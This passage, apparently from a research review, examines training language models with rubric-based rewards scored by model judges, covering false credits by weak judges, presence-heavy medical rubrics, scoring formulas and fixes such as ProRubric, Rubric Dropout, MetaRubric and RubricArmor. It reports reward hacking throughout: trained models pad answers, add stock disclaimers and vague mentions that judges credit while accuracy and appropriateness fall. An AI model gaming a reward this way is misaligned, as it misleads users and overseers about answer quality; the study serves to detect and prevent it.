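The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. A judge that scores borderline criteria inconsistently would produce some false new credits even if the model learned nothing, which may explain part of the high starting rates. The scores are therefore a useful check. Under the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's score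 on HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then fell to 0.28. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The panel could also be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1 (out of 100), and the strong training judge did equally well. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, four to six points below the strong one, yet in training it gave about seven times as many false credits. A judge can therefore look nearly adequate on a fixed set of answers and still do a lot of harm when used to train a model, because training favours the answers it wrongly accepts.

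Marking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

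### Three recurring errors

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and used language models to explain and sort them. They found three kinds of error, which these invented replies to the patient illustrate:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Advises staying home and not cooking for others | Advises only staying home |
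| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Names a stomach virus as the likely cause | Says the illness probably spread at the party |
| Accepting something vaguely related | 29.4% | Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | Tells her to watch her symptoms |

Better criteria might prevent some of these errors. For example, the first criterion in the table could be split in two. But the judges' instructions already said that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, and the weak judge often gave credit anyway. With the same rubrics and instructions, the strong judge made far fewer errors, though they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that criteria are hard to apply even after they are written down.

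### Higher scores and worse answers

A stronger judge didn't make up for the gaps in the rubrics. After the medical training with the strong judge, the panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

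The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It covered more of what a patient might want to know, but it also contained more padding, digressions and false statements.

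Comparing the four runs also gives a rough idea of how much harm came from the judge. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one (slightly different from the table's figure, apparently because it comes from GPT-5.4 alone). In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the weak judge thus avoided more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The rubrics don't account for all of the remaining decline, since even the strong judge gave some false credit.

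In this experiment, a weak judge did more damage than an incomplete rubric. That counts against the view that setting the standard is always the hard part. However, a developer can pay for a better judge but can't add a missing criterion until someone notices it is missing.

### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer included and too little to avoiding errors. They distinguish presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something ("lists at least three symptoms"), from absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or other undesirable content ("contains no incorrect medical statements"). A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

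In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduce a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer it: between one and four, most often at two or three. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but a model can score much higher by adding material than by leaving it out.

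A model could hardly guess such demands from the question. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the original model the medical rubrics, its answers scored 0.75 with the panel, compared with 0.25 without them. It already had most of the required knowledge, and much of what it lacked was knowing what the rubric's author wanted. A model can make up for that by learning to include more of everything.

The imbalance may be hard to avoid because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could mislead or confuse. A doctor can name six facts that belong in an answer about norovirus, but few would think to forbid a paragraph on the history of the virus. The usual scoring formula adds to the problem because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

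The model's progress fits this explanation. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing more medicine. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

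### Is the rubric really to blame?

The judges that worked without the rubric still had written instructions to score five qualities, count false claims, and rate a short accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric for each question with a short general one that penalises exactly what the detailed rubric neglected, so some disagreement was built into the design.

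The factual correctness scale also counted errors regardless of answer length. Five or more false claims earned the lowest score, whether the answer made ten claims or fifty. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. So the trained model may have been about as reliable per sentence as before but written more sentences. A patient who acts on one of the extra false claims is still worse off, but this is a different problem from the model becoming less accurate.

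All the judges in this comparison were models. The experts had checked only how well the panel marks single criteria, and nobody asked them which of two whole answers they preferred. Both answers came from AI, so model judges' occasional preference for AI-written prose can't explain the result. A doctor might still value completeness more than the judges did, or mind the extra length less.

The explanation in terms of presence and absence also rests only on a correlation. A direct test would train the same model on rubrics that give more weight to absence-based criteria and see whether the quality of its answers held up. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this test but didn't run it. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance, although the original model came out ahead overall in all four runs.

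### Rubrics written by physicians

RubricHub's rubrics may be bad because machines wrote them. For HealthBench, by comparison, physicians wrote the rubrics, helped decide what to evaluate, and checked a model's grading against their own, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI produced some of the conversations with models and others by having people try to make models fail, and selected them for difficulty.

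The physicians wrote most criteria for one particular conversation and gave each one positive or negative points. Another 34, called consensus criteria, apply to many conversations and cover behaviour such as referring emergencies to a hospital. Writing for a particular case gives a physician something concrete to respond to, as it did for the clinicians who assessed Hyperscribe. But *GAPS* (2025), a paper on a competing benchmark, objects that the physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. The research on stated weights suggests the objection is fair.

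The listed criteria seem mostly sound. *Position* (2026) compared the 985 clinical criteria in a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with medical guidelines. A model found that the guidelines supported 89% of the criteria and contradicted 28 of them. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the list is complete.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts on the consensus criteria, usually two per case, and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The physicians agreed on the other 77.5%, but they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases.

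Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. Neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion accounted for much of the disagreement. Missing information in the patient's question more than doubled the odds of physicians disagreeing, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer scenarios might help physicians agree, but only slightly, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation. HealthBench also chose these criteria for strong agreement, so physicians may well disagree more about criteria that a colleague wrote for a single conversation.

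HealthBench is less one-sided than RubricHub, with 76.1% of its weight on what a response should contain and 22.5% on what it should leave out. About 30% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe something to avoid, counted by number rather than weight. Physicians evidently list faults more often than the models that wrote RubricHub did, but they also mostly list what a response should contain.

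Doctors do badly on these rubrics. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while models from April 2025 scored 0.49. The rubrics give points for thorough coverage, so a doctor who tells a patient only the two things that matter that night will miss most of the points. This probably explains part of such a large gap, although the models may also have given better answers.

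Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, using the model they had trained on RubricHub. Leaving out ties, the trained model scored higher on the rubric while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 33% of questions, compared with 70% on RubricHub. The researchers see the smaller conflict as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. However, the judges without the rubric also saw less harm on HealthBench, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The physicians' rubrics can't explain that, because the model never trained on them and these judges never saw them. The questions must have made a difference too, since they led to shorter answers (about 3,400 characters).

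In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on HealthBench's criteria, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Both runs led to reward hacking, even though physicians had written the criteria. The training score rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models, which applied the same kind of rubric more strictly, kept falling.

Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%. For example, one criterion required the model to ask where a heart patient lived, because check-up schedules vary by region. The model got credit for saying only that schedules vary. This test is harder for a judge than ordinary marking because the edited answers keep general remarks on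 the right topic, but training tends to produce such remarks.

### Hiding criteria at random

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, a model can learn one trick and use it every time. For instance, opening every answer with a bulleted summary may earn the points for "well organised" whatever the summary contains. Yang and colleagues propose hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, usually 30 to 50% of them. The same remaining criteria apply to all 16 answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable, and the selection changes the next time the question comes up. They call this Rubric Dropout, after dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

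Randomly hiding criteria doesn't change which answers do best on average. Suppose one answer beats its rival by 6 points because of a single criterion worth 6, and another does so because of six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second is from 2 to 4 points in more than three quarters of cases. Answers that are better on many criteria therefore get a steadier reward than answers that are better on only one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

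They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on other questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used HealthBench's hardest questions and ResearchQA, a set of research questions with their own rubrics. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, in per cent:

| Test and training method | Best score | Average late in training |
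|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A developer who trained on the full ResearchQA-style rubrics and stopped at the best point would have a better model (67.5) than one who hid half the criteria and kept training (57.4). The method is most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria worked worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

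Chance may also account for some of the gains. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration once, but they trained a model with 4 billion parameters twice on the medical questions with half the criteria hidden. Its scores late in training averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. It had scored 23.2 with the full rubric, so only one of the two runs showed a gain. The larger gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be due to chance.

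A variant hides similar criteria together. In the rubric for nursemaid's elbow, several criteria require the same age range in different words, so if only one is hidden, the others still reward the same sentence. The reported results favour this variant for every model size and in both fields. But in the only setting with repeated runs, it scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair and 2.8 points higher in the later pair.

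Hiding criteria during training can't make up for a missing one, such as a criterion that penalises padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to repairs during training in general, and argues for correcting the rubric before training begins.

### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for missing criteria while the model trains. For each question, the method pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria remain, and the judge uses them alongside the original ones for the next update. This resembles Sadler's advice to judge actual work first and then explain the judgement, except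 that a model does both.

They also argue mathematically that if true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in each training update can't exceed a limit proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. Adding a true criterion lowers that limit. The argument assumes that a complete list of criteria exists, which Sadler denies, and that the added criteria are correct.

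Their own example shows how the second assumption can fail. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues describe as a desirable quality the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this claim would reward a mistake.

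The team tested the method on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Because such judges tend to prefer long answers, the benchmark also reports a win rate adjusted for length. In this experiment, people had written the original rubrics:

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Machine-written rubrics | 39.5% | 28.2% |
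| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus new criteria from comparison with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written, plus new criteria from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removes the whole gain. This suggests that training on a list of desired contents lengthens answers even when people write the list. It also supports part of Mahmoud and colleagues' account with a different set of rubrics. The new criteria add two to three points that length doesn't explain. Some of them penalise excessive detail and enumeration, which the original rubrics rarely mentioned. But adding the same general criteria to every question achieved most of that improvement at lower cost.

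### Rewording criteria during training

Fan and Yoon's fix, MetaRubric, changes both the wording of the criteria and how the judge gives credit. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. An answer that states the wrong sample size contains the required content but doesn't satisfy the criterion, so it gets little credit.

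Between stages of training, a model rewrites criteria that the answers have shown to be ambiguous. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on other answers and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the model being trained often fails. By the end, it had revised 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria used in training, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46.

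Because revisions must preserve the original meaning, they can't add an omitted requirement. A separate part of the score addresses omissions by judging each answer's relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that fails completely on any of the three loses half its score. In effect, every question gets a few general criteria that penalize what an answer lacks. Fan and Yoon tested removing other parts of their method but not this one, so its contribution is unknown.

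MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary training on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, across three models trained once each. Better wording may not have produced the gain. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of one model on the final, revised rubric, it scored 9.0%, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary training on the original rubric. They suggest that revising the rubric helps because each revision addresses the mistakes the model is making at the time. If so, the revised rubric may be of little use for training the next model.

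## How criteria are weighted and added up

Even a complete list of criteria leaves two questions open: how much each criterion should count, and whether an answer can make up for failing one by meeting others. Most rubrics settle both with the formula that scored the replies about the stomach virus:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (total of the positive weights)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *s* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

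Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one critical criterion, telling the patient to call an ambulance, with a weight of 5. It also has four easy criteria, such as advising rest, with a weight of 2 each. The weights total 13.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Misses the critical point, meets all four easy criteria | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Meets the critical point and one easy criterion | 7/13 = 0.54 |

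The formula gives a higher score to the answer that leaves out the ambulance, because small merits can compensate for a serious omission. To prevent this through weights alone, the author would have to give the critical criterion a weight above 8, the combined weight of the four easy ones. This gets awkward in a long rubric. With 26 ordinary criteria of weight 1 and four critical ones, each critical criterion would need a weight above 26, and the ordinary ones would make up less than a fifth of the total. The author would also have to know which criteria are critical.

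### Why training favours the easy criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed the decline in their medical model's answers partly on what the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames much of it on the scoring formula. A model in training gains the same amount for meeting an easy criterion as a hard one, so it does best to start with the easiest.

Suppose a model meets the critical criterion in the example 50% of the time and each easy one 30% of the time. If it gets better at recognising emergencies and meets the critical criterion 60% of the time, its average score rises by 0.5/13, or about 0.04. If it instead learns to end every answer with four stock sentences that meet the easy criteria, its average score rises by 5.6/13, or about 0.43.

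The researchers checked for this incentive before training anything. They edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Both changes were smaller than the 1.1 points that paraphrasing alone added.

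They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which is that a referral shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

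### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, turns a checklist into a "protocol-level rubric". A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, then rewrites each group as a short description. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it meets all of them. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault earns nothing for the group, whatever else it contains.

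One rubric in the training data has 32 criteria for judging answers about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the first group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

In the chest pain example, suppose one group, worth 9 points, contains the critical criterion and two of the easy ones, and another group, worth 4 points, contains the other two easy ones.

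| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| All four easy criteria, no ambulance | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Ambulance and the two easy criteria in its group | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ambulance and one easy criterion | 0.54 | 0 |

Grouping halves the score of the answer without the ambulance. A model that already meets the two easy criteria in the first group now gains 9 points instead of 5 for adding the critical one. But the short answer that mentions the ambulance gets no points, so it still ranks below the one that doesn't. The benefit therefore depends on which criteria share a group, and points earned in one group can still make up for points missed in another.

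### Testing the formula separately from the criteria

To find out how much the formula mattered, the researchers trained the same model with different scoring methods, three times each:

| Scoring method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
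| Weighted sum, plus one general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, plus one general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, so the formula caused some of the loss. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. But the judge did just as well as ProRubric when it read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10. Partial credit for a group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. In all the successful methods, no criterion earns points by itself. In medicine, then, written criteria may be more useful as a guide to a holistic judgement than as items to add up. In science, however, a single overall score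 helped much less than ProRubric did.

The test of heavier weights was fairly mild. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria they considered critical and gave duplicates and formatting rules no weight. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria would have made up only about 38% of the total, so a response could still offset much of the loss from failing them by meeting other criteria.

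The general criterion is whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria matter too. The researchers left it out of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same thing as the test.

No method in the table brought appropriateness back to its starting level. One method trained the model to imitate the sample answer with the best rubric score from each set of six. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but the model did worse than ProRubric on a medical exam and a science exam.

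The size of the problem also depends on the judge and the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by only 8.2 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge. In creative and practical writing, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points on a similar test, and the researchers don't know why.

### When the judge gets one criterion wrong

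Grouping makes each mistake by the judge affect the score more. In the car accident rubric, the weights total 233. If the judge wrongly fails a criterion worth 7 points, the score under a weighted sum drops by 3% of the total. If that criterion belongs to the group on possible causes, the score under strict grouping drops by all 118 of the group's points, or 51%.

Weak judges make such mistakes often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment had 6.8% false negatives and 10.3% false positives. These add up to the 17% of verdicts on which the judge disagreed with the panel, so they must be shares of all verdicts. The judge therefore failed more than 6.8% of the criteria that answers met. Even at 6.8%, if errors were independent, an answer that met all eight criteria in a group would get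 credit for the group only 57% of the time (0.932⁸).

Grouping does offer some protection against false credit, the more common error. An answer that misses two criteria in a group earns the group's points only if the judge wrongly accepts both. ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on each group's description, so errors don't combine in quite this way, but one verdict can still decide half the score. The researchers didn't measure how much harm a wrong verdict does. Partial credit should reduce that harm, and in their tests it barely lowered performance.

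Larger groups can also slow learning. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, all eight answers to a question received the same score about two thirds of the time, so the training algorithm could learn nothing from those answers.

### Gates and prerequisites

A simpler way to stop compensation is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails a mandatory criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, uses one, and FrontierCode's blockers work the same way. In the chest pain example, a gate gives a score of 0 to the answer without the ambulance and leaves the other at 0.54, which is the right order. The drawback is that a single mandatory criterion wrongly marked as failed also sets the whole score to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly less strict gate, which sets the score to zero if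 an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses criteria that depend on one another. For instance, stating the right dose doesn't help a patient if the answer recommends the wrong drug. The method represents these dependencies as a graph, so an answer can't get full credit for a detail if it failed that detail's prerequisite. A person or a model has to identify the dependencies for every question.

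The choice of formula may matter less when nobody trains a model on the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the formula that combined them into a score. Neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the evaluation. This is compatible with the training results, since a fixed set of answers contains few that a model has tailored to the formula.

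### Equal weights with unequal influence

A criterion's weight in a rubric also differs from its real influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that list two warning signs and 5% of those that don't. The difference, or gain, is 0.90. For a vaguer criterion, such as reassuring the patient, the judge might pass 70% of the answers that meet it and 40% of those that don't, a gain of 0.30. With equal weights, the first criterion influences the average score three times as much as the second. A rubric that mixes precise and vague criteria gives the precise ones more influence, even if its author considers them equally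 important.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with the correct verdicts available. The share of groups of answers that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on it. Limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers worked better.

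### An audit of expert-written rubrics

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, looked for badly chosen weights in rubrics that experts had written for two benchmarks. GDPval (OpenAI, 2025) tests models on professional work, such as reviewing how paramedics handled suspected heart attacks. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building a small program with an exact output format. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the writers had given more weight to criteria that an expert panel considered less essential.

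However, the panel contained no people. GPT-5.5 played five experts for each task. For the paramedic review, they included a medical director, a heart specialist and a documentation auditor. The audit scores each criterion with the content validity ratio, a standard measure in test design:

(number who call it essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If four of the five call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. Anything above zero counts as core.

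The finding therefore shows only that human authors and a model disagreed about ten rubrics. One model played all five roles, so they are also likely to share its misconceptions. Some of the ten are probably mistakes, because people know poorly how they weight criteria, but a panel of practitioners would have to confirm which.

Bad weighting is one of nine faults in Qi and colleagues' taxonomy. To develop it, three experts critiqued 85 rubrics, then GPT-5.2 proposed categories and the experts revised them. Three of the faults make verdicts unreliable, and the other six make the rubric measure the wrong thing.

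| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | A summary must be "clear", with no explanation of what counts |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the judge has no answer key |
| Bundled requirements | One 10-point item covers accuracy, brevity and style |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a subject line, but no criterion checks for one |
| Rigidity | A program must use one particular library when several would work |
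| Redundancy | Three separate items all reward clear writing |
| Hackability | An answer earns full marks for any ten pros and ten cons |
| Misalignment | A haiku about winter must cite five academic sources |
| Miscalibrated weighting | A decision memo earns 15 points for its filename, headings and one figure, but 1 for the right decision |

A memo that made the wrong decision could score 15/16, or 94%, on the last of these.

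The first version of the paper listed eight kinds of rubric fault, not including weighting. The later version adds weighting, separates rigidity from misalignment, and drops a category for rubrics that give good and bad answers similar scores. In the first version, annotators found misaligned or rigid criteria in 63% of human-written rubrics and 20% of machine-written ones. They found subjective language in 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the machine-written ones. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 machine-written rubrics.

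### Injecting faults and finding them

The first version tested detection by comparing automatic labels with human ones on 50 rubrics. In the later version, Qi and colleagues instead damaged sound rubrics on purpose, so that they knew which fault each contained. A model rewrote a chosen share of the criteria, for example by replacing a factual requirement with a keyword count. A program deleted criteria to simulate omissions and moved weight from core criteria to the others to simulate bad weighting.

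They then measured signals of quality, such as the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and the overlap between them. A probe, a classifier that uses these signals, scored 75.0% at detecting the faults, while a frontier model prompted directly scored 56.7%. Separate measurements worked better here than a model's overall assessment, but the opposite happened when the medical judge scored whole answers.

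Making half of a rubric's criteria hackable lowered the average content validity ratio by 2.8 standard deviations, and a panel of three other models found nearly as large a drop. Ungrounded criteria were much harder to spot. Deleting criteria mainly shortened the list, and the remaining ones looked as good as before. The gaps are easy to see beside the original rubric, but someone auditing a new rubric has no complete list for comparison. Merging criteria made them seem more relevant on average, so a rubric's writer could raise that measure without improving the rubric.

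### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding and closing gaps in a rubric. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the answer really has a serious fault. A third revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a change. In one example from the paper, the only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric covers the location too.

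This automates the test that Cognition's task authors carry out by hand, but one model plays all the roles. If the model doesn't recognise a fault, neither the attack nor the check will reveal it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker's errors can end up in the rubric.

RubricArmor tested its rubrics on pairs of answers from nine sets of questions. They gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

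The team also trained three small models on 2,000 user questions and compared RubricArmor with the other ways of generating rubrics. It came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, though never by more than 1.6 points. RubricArmor raised the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the next-best method raised it to 22.8%. All three models also improved by 2.0 to 3.3 points on HealthBench's hardest questions, although their training questions weren't specifically medical.

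RubricArmor doesn't address compensation, where an answer fails the most important criterion but makes up the points on others. It counts an attack as successful only if the bad answer meets every criterion, so it never searches for such answers. It also weights all criteria equally, which in the chest pain example would give 4/5 to the answer without the ambulance and 2/5 to the one with it.

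## Learning criteria from expert writing

RubricArmor repairs a rubric without consulting an expert. If models can do that well, experts may not need to state their standards. A model could write the criteria from general knowledge or infer them from experts' existing work. Inferring them is attractive because experts often apply standards that they don't mention when they describe their work.

### Rubrics that models write unaided

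In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-14B, write rubrics for HealthBench questions and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' 14 criteria cover what to do if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby and how to treat heavy bleeding after the birth. The model's ten criteria are more general and include listing red flags and recommending a transfer.

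The model also assigned negative points to five criteria that describe things a good answer does, such as not downplaying the urgency. Under the usual formula, an answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. Mistakes like this may explain why physicians' answers averaged slightly below zero on the model's rubrics but 0.37 on the physicians' rubrics.

On average, about 56% of the criteria in each rubric, the physicians' and the model's, had no close match in the other. These figures depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. When Dhole and Agichtein halved the required similarity, the share of unmatched model criteria fell to 9%. A more practical measure is whether the two rubrics rank answers alike, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.43.

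Showing the model rubrics that physicians wrote for 20 similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55, while rubrics for 20 random questions raised it to 0.47. This approach reduces the experts' work but still relies on criteria they wrote.

Matching the experts doesn't always improve a rubric either. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour rewards suggesting light pressure to help a long labour along, but also penalises advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which tests machine-written rubrics for financial research, rewarding enumeration helped most on a benchmark whose expert rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't ask for.

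Evidence on whether machine-written rubrics improve judging is mixed. In RubricBench, judges did better with criteria they had written themselves than with none. But Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which rubrics generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that a model judging attempts to reproduce published research agreed with human rankings better when it had a separate rubric for each task than when it had one fixed prompt. Even with the rubrics, it disagreed with people on several tasks.

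Models also write different rubrics each time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each programming task. Each had about ten criteria, but the same patch's score varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. A developer who generates a single rubric wouldn't see this variation.

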